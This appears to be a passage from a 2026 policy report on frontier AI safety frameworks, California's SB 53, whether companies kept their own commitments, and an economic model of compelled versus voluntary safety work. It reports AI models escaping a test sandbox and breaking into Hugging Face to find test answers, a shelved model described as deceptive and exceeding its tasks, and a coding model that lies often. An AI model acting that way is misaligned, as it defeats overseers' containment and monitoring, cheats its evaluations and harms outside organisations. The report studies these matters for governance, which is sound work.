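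Legal liability does not seem to be the only thing that makes companies cautious about promising, because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February even though it was in a voluntary document. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. For example, SL5, a security standard for model weights from the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considers it currently unachievable and expects that meeting it would take help from national security agencies.

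Competition was also a major reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that if it paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. By this account, Anthropic valued safety work but couldn't do it alone without falling behind. No law required it to drop the promise or stopped its rivals from racing.

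In the RSP, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for models that cross the AI research threshold, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it makes no firm promise to do so.

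The pause probably would not have survived in the binding document, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic amend the document as long as it published a justification. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words. The law would have mattered only if a model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic had carried on before changing the text. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". The law prevents little more than that, and it is doubtful that it prevents even that. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0. Readers could not have learned the direction or substance of 58 of them from Anthropic's explanation, and the explanation contained no sign at all of 27. One of those 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger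 safeguards.

### The pressure to find nothing

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, says the old thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. His argument against the thresholds would apply to laws as well.

The argument depends on the test being ambiguous and the consequence being severe. Suppose a company's evaluators think there is a 40 per cent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. If crossing it means better filters and a few weeks of work, the company can act as if the model has crossed it. But if the company would have to stop for a year while competitors continue, everyone involved has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing, and they can always put off the conclusion without lying by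 asking for one more test.

The tests are ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

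Anthropic's actions in these cases give some support to Karnofsky's view that the pressure hadn't yet distorted its judgement. It turned on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that it needed them. But it says it could implement them at reasonable cost, so this was an easy case, and a pause would have been much harder.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to let a company decide for itself whether it has triggered an expensive duty. It is less clearly a reason to remove the duty, since the decision could go to someone who wouldn't lose money if the duty applied. The argument is also convenient for the company making it, but the problem it describes would be worse at a reluctant developer, where the people reading the same ambiguous results would have hoped to find nothing.

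Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that the old pause commitment always had an escape clause. In the original RSP, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. On their account, the old policy started with high safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others did less, while the new one starts with lower safeguards and adds to them if others do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

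They conclude that it's better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it won't follow. They like the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. They also note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguards. But they worry that it is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a report admitting that the risk is high and explaining why Anthropic is going ahead anyway may draw very little reaction.

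I would put more weight on that worry than they do, if the promise had any chance of being kept. <br>

A public promise makes it more costly to go ahead, which is much of the point of making one.

Williams and Freund also argued that a company which blames competition for its weaker promises should push harder for rules that bind its competitors. Anthropic (2026) proposed such rules in June 2026. They would require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had mitigated them, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. Proposing a law is much easier than obeying one, but we would expect a company to propose one if its reluctance came mainly from competition.

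### What the other companies had promised before

The industry had made few strong voluntary promises for the law to weaken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a late 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored only 52 per cent.

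The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. But whatever one thinks of the criteria, the last figure shows that companies could have improved greatly just by copying each other. The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how the law affected these promises, but it does show that the voluntary standard was low at most companies. A thin binding framework may be no worse than what many of them already had.

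### OpenAI makes the same split

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53. OpenAI kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. As at Anthropic, the legal document covers more than the voluntary one. It includes harmful manipulation and a general category for loss of control, and it covers harm starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The voluntary framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026).

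OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards and doesn't tie particular ones to a tier. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts, and its legal department oversees changes to the framework.

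The voluntary framework ties capabilities to action more directly. Samadi explains that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

OpenAI's legal document is firmer on one point. In it, OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model until the remaining risk is acceptable. The voluntary framework, as Zhu notes, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The legal document has no such exception. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. To prove a breach, California would more or less have to show that OpenAI had itself judged a model too risky and released it anyway.

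### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For these three companies, the most useful evidence is how they changed their main safety frameworks after SB 53 took effect, though these may not be the exact documents they rely on under the law. The table gives Zhu's counts of material changes in every 2026 revision that the study traced in this way.

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
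|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 3.0) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Meta added far more commitments than it weakened, and Google DeepMind strengthened more than it weakened. xAI did the opposite and published no account of what it had changed. The counts weight every commitment equally, so losing a promise to pause matters no more in them than losing a minor promise about procedure. Claude models did much of the coding of the changes, and no second person coded them independently, so small differences mean little.

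The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found a similar contrast in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, where Meta rose and xAI fell. The French developer Mistral came last although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta had not, so a signature was a poor guide to the result. The Institute also faulted Chinese companies for deferring passively to regulation. China's rules mostly concern content, so a company that waits for them to cover loss of control may do nothing about it for years.

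### Did the law cause any of this?

The two compliance frameworks exist because of the law, as both companies say, but it is much harder to show that the law weakened or strengthened anything else. In the revisions Zhu traced, 78 per cent of the changes made to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect weakened them, as did 72 per cent of those made afterwards. Companies were therefore already loosening their promises. Before 2026, for instance, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold defined by AI progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 with a vaguer comparison with "historical rates".

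Most of the later weakenings in the table are Anthropic's or xAI's, and Anthropic's are in the document it keeps outside the law. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls from 76 per cent before the law to 60 per cent after it. This drop may not show an improvement, because the two periods cover different companies, with OpenAI's revision only in the earlier period and Meta's only in the later one.

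The date the law took effect is also a poor dividing line, because companies had about three months between the signing of SB 53 and its entry into force to remove promises they didn't want a court to read. Over the same period, their models became more capable, competition intensified and the federal government lost interest in safety rules, any of which could have changed what the companies were willing to promise. A convincing test would compare these companies with similar frontier developers that none of these laws affected, but the nearest candidates, in China, differ from the American companies in too many other ways.

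## Have developers kept to the safety rules they wrote?

Outside critics have accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking their own safety rules. None of the companies has admitted it. They usually reply that the rule meant something narrower or didn't cover the model in question. No court or regulator has yet ruled on any of the accusations.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping purely voluntary promises. From 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per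 cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without disclosing how, but outsiders couldn't tell. The safety frameworks that companies have published since then are more specific, so critics can at least compare what a company does with what it wrote.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" requirement

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Much of what the framework requires for that rating concerns outsiders who might steal or misuse the model. But OpenAI also promised safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means protection against the model deceiving staff or sabotaging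 their work while the company uses it.

OpenAI took the misuse part seriously. Its testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking one component of the safeguards. It did much less about misalignment. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

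The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It said the model had not shown that autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

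The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. Another part of the document also counts against OpenAI's reading, even though it is natural to want a safeguard only where the risk exists. That part lists the arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model can't act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it is odd for it also to be a reason why the requirement never applied. OpenAI could have written the report, made the argument there, and let its internal Safety Advisory Group judge it. In April 2025, when nobody had anything to gain from either reading, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* read the text much as the critics later did, although it added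 the word "probably".

The factual half of OpenAI's defence is also doubtful. The company admitted in the model's system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. In the same card, it wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and running multi-stage attacks.

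OpenAI also treated its own uncertainty inconsistently. It couldn't rule out a High rating for cybersecurity, so it gave the model that rating, which added safeguards for customers. It couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but it proceeded as if the model lacked that ability, which spared OpenAI a constraint on its own research.

The promise was probably binding. OpenAI published the separate document that it now names as its SB 53 framework only on 28 May, so the Preparedness Framework was probably its framework under the law in February. No authority has confirmed this. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

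### The models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models showed the kind of autonomy that the company had judged absent in February. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. They had reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

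This raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

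Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading, but conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws the models exploited may not have been severe enough. The alternative test, which requires a novel attack by a model given a general goal, seems easier to meet. OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended or whether the attack was novel.

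OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. Then on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and described Astra as the first model to receive it, which implies that OpenAI had not rated the models that did break in as Critical.

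There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. Johnston thought the definition might require severe exploits like these. But OpenAI alone decides, and it did not explain why the July models failed the alternative test.

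It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, which the framework allowed if OpenAI had already specified safeguards fit for the Critical level. The promise is weaker than it sounds because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified those safeguards, although a separate rule requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on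 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra.

#### The safeguards that were missing in July

Johnston pointed out that the July models also undermined OpenAI's February defence. They had high cyber capability and, apparently, long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's narrower reading the company should have had safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI might answer that the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment and that a test isn't deployment. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

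In September OpenAI added that it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time of the incident would have prevented it. OpenAI hadn't applied those safeguards to the test, and its rules didn't clearly require it to. A later experiment gives some idea of how much their absence mattered. OpenAI gave models hard hacking tasks with tempting targets planted in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

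OpenAI's promise to halt development probably had no legal force in July. By then, its framework under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework, which repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word as its top cyber tier but doesn't require OpenAI to stop development. The framework is more definite about containment, stating that OpenAI runs models in a sandbox with restricted outward access "by default". In July, the models escaped from their sandbox. OpenAI could argue, on a literal reading, that it still kept this promise, because it had promised to use a sandbox but not that the sandbox would contain the models.

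### xAI's limit on lying

xAI made a commitment that left much less to interpretation. Its August 2025 framework, which came six months after the deadline it had set itself, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports the company's justification: the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply.

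The limit, as Gallagher describes it, had no exception for coding models, though xAI's reasoning is understandable, since people using a coding tool may seldom ask it the sort of question that MASK contains. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is if anything greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only talks. A coding model that lies about whether its program passed a test can do damage that its user won't notice for some time. This looks like the clearest breach of the four. Both numbers were public, so xAI could hardly dispute the score, only whether the rule applied.

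xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls just below the limit only if it measures dishonesty.) That complied with the rule. A score so close to the limit could be luck, or xAI could have adjusted the model until it passed, and the number alone can't settle which. Either way, a model that lies in nearly half of such tests isn't reassuring, and this is a good example of minimal compliance with a weak rule that the company set for itself.

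xAI's 50 per cent limit on lying was a voluntary promise. SB 53 was not in force when xAI released either model. The EU's duties for the most capable models had begun to apply in August 2025, but they did not include such a limit, and the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year.

### Google's Deep Think

Google's case depends on when an improved product counts as a new model. Google committed in its safety framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

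The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Asked again, Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for seven days people used a frontier model while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation.

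It is hard to call this increase in scores immaterial. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but Google's commitment refers to performance, not danger. The increase is still less striking than it looks, because a mode that uses more computing on each question should beat the ordinary model. An earlier version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison.

If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to report them in time. That would be less serious for safety, though possibly more serious in law, because SB 53 was in force by then and requires a transparency report at release. If Gallagher's inference is right, that report may have come a week late, regardless of Google's own framework. The Midas Project made the accusations against both Google and xAI, and it is also the main source here for both companies' responses.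 This matters more for Google, because its defence depends on evaluations that only Google has seen.

### What the enforcers have done

By 5 December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty against any company for breaking a safety framework or a frontier AI safety law. SB 53 had been in effect for only eleven months, the European Commission had been able to fine frontier AI providers for only four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

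California has gone furthest. In February its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), although the xAI investigation concerned sexualised images, not catastrophic risk. In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena around the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

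In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53, and it does not let the defendant write the standard. The suit may therefore show more about what general law can do to a careless developer than about whether a company has to obey its own framework.

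Other states have relied on general law too. In an August letter to OpenAI, a group of attorneys general complained that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The group thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

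By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority, which would leave the EU's rules with much the same gap as OpenAI's own.

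All known enforcement over catastrophic risk has followed break-ins at real organisations. Critics alleged that developers broke promises with GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think, but nobody could identify a victim. No authority has publicly acted in those cases, though there may be confidential investigations. Still, a developer deciding today whether to skip a safeguard would probably conclude that it is unlikely to be penalised unless something goes visibly wrong.

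### Holding back without an order

OpenAI has also taken burdensome safety measures that no authority ordered. After the July incident, it stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then restored these uses one by one. It extended its monitoring, which by its own estimate took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

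OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned release. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's October launch. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

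OpenAI ran the tests, accepted an unwelcome result and lost at least some weeks to its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only looks for reasons to find no problem. In February it had interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favour, but the evidence in September seems to have been clearer, and OpenAI acted on it.

It is less certain that a reluctant developer would have done the same. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so shelving the model was partly a decision about quality. California was also already investigating OpenAI, and another incident would have been disastrous. The law may also have mattered, because OpenAI's legal framework promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. Releasing a model that its own staff had recorded as failing could have given the Attorney General a fairly simple case. This is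 only a possibility, since OpenAI's alignment standards may not be the same as its legal test of acceptable risk. If it is right, a self-written rule can restrain a company that tests its models honestly but does little to restrain one that avoids learning whether its models fail.

### Interpretation, scope and revision

When a rule is vague, a company can most easily avoid it through interpretation, because the company that wrote the rule also decides what it means, usually before outsiders know there is a question. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI's ambiguity in February would have counted against OpenAI, and companies would have a reason to write clearly. No court has yet said whether SB 53 works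 this way, and judges may be reluctant to penalize a company over unclear text.

A precise rule is harder to reinterpret, but a company can still argue about what it covers. xAI could not reinterpret its 50 per cent limit, so it declared that the limit didn't cover coding models. Google first replied that its update was not a new model. A rule's scope can also leave a gap that nobody planned, as may have happened with OpenAI's tests in July. These gaps are harder for an outsider to find than disputed wording, because a company seldom publishes a report on a model it has decided to leave out.

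Revising a rule is the legally safest way to avoid it, since SB 53 lets a company amend its own framework. Anthropic openly removed its promise to pause this way. OpenAI announced in February that future versions of its framework would spell out the narrower meaning it had just relied on, which would settle the dispute in its favour. But OpenAI's plans in August pointed towards stricter monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment, and a ban on revisions would have preserved the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The timing and direction of a change are better evidence of evasion than the change itself. A company that weakens a rule just after a model has run into it deserves much more suspicion than one that tightens a rule after it has failed.

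## Why might compelled safety work be worse than voluntary work?

A legal requirement can lead a developer to do more of the safety work that inspectors can check and less of the work they can't. People have long had a similar argument about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't measure.

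Holmstrom and Milgrom generalized this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employer who wants several things done but can measure only some of them. They used the model to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's effort away from these. In the model, if the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

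This result depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. A teacher who would never have taught creative thinking can't cut back on it. If the same is true of AI companies, a badly designed law puts more safety work at risk at a committed developer than at an indifferent one.

### A developer with two kinds of work

Suppose a developer does an amount *m* of measured safety work, such as running standard evaluations, and an amount *u* of unmeasured work, such as letting good testers follow a hunch. It values each unit of either kind at *v*, its own concern for safety. The law adds a reward *r* for each unit of measured work, perhaps through protection from lawsuits. The developer gains

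(*v* + *r*)*m* + *vu*

and pays

(*m*² + *u*²)/2 + *mu*/2.

The squares make each further unit cost more than the last. The final term makes each kind of work more expensive when the company does more of the other, because both need the same people and computing power. The developer keeps adding work until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

*v* + *r* = *m* + *u*/2 and *v* = *u* + *m*/2.

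Solving them gives *m* = (2*v* + 4*r*)/3 and *u* = (2*v* − 2*r*)/3. If that would make *u* negative, then *u* is zero and *m* = *v* + *r*.

Without the law, a committed developer with *v* = 3 chooses *m* = 2 and *u* = 2. If the law adds a reward of *r* = 1.5, the developer moves to *m* = 4 and *u* = 1. A reluctant developer with *v* = 0 does nothing without the law and chooses *m* = 1.5 and *u* = 0 with it.

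Whether this is good depends on how much each kind of work contributes to safety. If measured work (*m*) and unmeasured work (*u*) contribute equally, safety is *m* + *u*, and it rises from 4 to 5 for the committed developer and from 0 to 1.5 for the reluctant one. If a unit of unmeasured work contributes three times as much, safety is *m* + 3*u*, and it falls from 8 to 7 for the committed developer but rises from 0 to 1.5 for the reluctant one. The committed developer gains two units of measured work for each unit of unmeasured work it gives up, so its safety falls whenever the weight on *u* is above 2, but nobody knows the true weight for AI.

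Replacing the reward with a legal minimum of *m* = 1.5 removes the problem for the committed developer, which already does 2 and has no reason to change. The indifferent developer has to spend 1.5²/2 = 1.125 to comply, so it complies if the expected penalty for refusing is larger. The minimum therefore gets the same work out of the indifferent developer as the reward did, without reducing the committed developer's unmeasured work. A minimum above 2 would reduce it. At a minimum of 3, for instance, the committed developer's unmeasured work would fall to 1.5 and its safety from 8 to 7.5.

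But most reluctant developers probably care a little, and the model's results for them are less encouraging. The table adds a half-hearted company with *v* = 1, and safety is defined as *m* + 3*u*.

| Developer | No rule | Reward of 1.5 per unit of *m* | Minimum of *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (*v* = 3) | *m* = 2, *u* = 2, safety 8 | *m* = 4, *u* = 1, safety 7 | *m* = 2, *u* = 2, safety 8 |
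| Half-hearted (*v* = 1) | *m* = 0.67, *u* = 0.67, safety 2.67 | *m* = 2.5, *u* = 0, safety 2.5 | *m* = 1.5, *u* = 0.25, safety 2.25 |
| Indifferent (*v* = 0) | *m* = 0, *u* = 0, safety 0 | *m* = 1.5, *u* = 0, safety 1.5 | *m* = 1.5, *u* = 0, safety 1.5 |

The half-hearted company is less safe under either rule than under none, because it meets the testing requirement partly by cutting the little exploratory work it did. A stricter minimum of *m* = 3 would end its unmeasured work entirely but raise its safety to 3, compared with 2.67 without regulation. The regulator would need an expected penalty above about 2.17, compared with 0.26 for the lower minimum. If both kinds of work count equally, neither rule makes any of the three companies less safe.

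The most doubtful assumption is that the two kinds of work compete. Someone who has spent weeks probing a model can probably run the required tests faster, and a strange test result may prompt a useful investigation. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when one task makes another cheaper, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger. If the last cost term here were −*mu*/2, the reward of 1.5 would lead even the indifferent developer to do *m* = 2 and *u* = 1, purely to save money on the tests.

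A company can also reduce the competition between tasks by dividing them among its workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis favours giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which for a developer might mean hiring a compliance team and keeping its researchers free of compliance work. That would help less if only a handful of people understood the AI model well enough to do either job. The economic model also assumes that the regulator measures *m* honestly, that rivals don't matter and that the law never changes *v*.

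### The price of getting caught

Deterrence theory is the source of the condition that the expected penalty (the fine times the chance of getting caught) must exceed the cost of compliance. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant this to cover white-collar offences and tax evasion as well as robbery.

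An indifferent developer facing a compliance cost of 1.125 would comply only if the fine exceeded 2.25 with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, or 11.25 with a 10 per cent chance. Suppose a required evaluation costs $5 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough even if detection were certain. The $600 million that the EU could fine Marlow would be enough if Marlow thought it had more than a 1 in 120 chance of paying it in full.

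Raising the maximum fine doesn't solve the problem of safety work whose quality can't be measured. If nobody can tell whether a company's testers were any good, the chance of a penalty for using bad ones is close to zero, so a bigger fine adds little to the expected penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability of conviction had more effect on crime than the size of the punishment, although no prominent theory explained why.

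Deterrence can work well even on people who don't much respect the rules, when offences are easy to see. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights on average, but they responded to the fine as strongly as everyone else. This is an encouraging sign that penalties could also influence reluctant developers, at least for safety work that is measured.

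### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty might also reduce *v* itself. The best-known evidence for this comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tracked late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four never had a fine.

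At the six centres, late pick-ups averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and in the last four weeks of the study the average was nearly 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that parents learned from the fine how serious the consequences of lateness were. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so parents who kept coming late might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. After the fine was introduced, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second is that parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness they shouldn't exploit, but after the fine saw her as selling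 a service they could buy as often as they liked.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the fine worked through information, a statute with a maximum penalty of $1 million could reassure an indifferent company that had imagined something worse. California limits this effect by keeping its older laws available, and the Attorney General has used them to sue OpenAI for public nuisance. If the fine turned an obligation into a purchase, the main loss would be at committed developers, since indifferent ones have no sense of obligation to lose. Executives at committed developers might start to see skipping a test as an expense instead of a betrayal.

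The day-care result is also much less general than its fame suggests. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the monthly average fell from about 159 late pick-ups to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin credit three features. The town consulted parents first, it explained the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and it made the fine rise with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion as a last resort. But they compared one year with the next in a single town, so something other than the fine may have caused part of the drop. In later online surveys about day care and taxes, people said that fines would make them behave better, but they didn't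 have to act on their answers.

A penalty can also improve some people's performance and worsen others' without changing the average. In a laboratory experiment, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious job that would fall partly on a partner if they didn't do it. When defaulters had to compensate the partner, average performance didn't change, because people who had earlier shown concern for others performed worse and more selfish people performed better. When the money went to the experimenter instead, the considerate people's performance improved.

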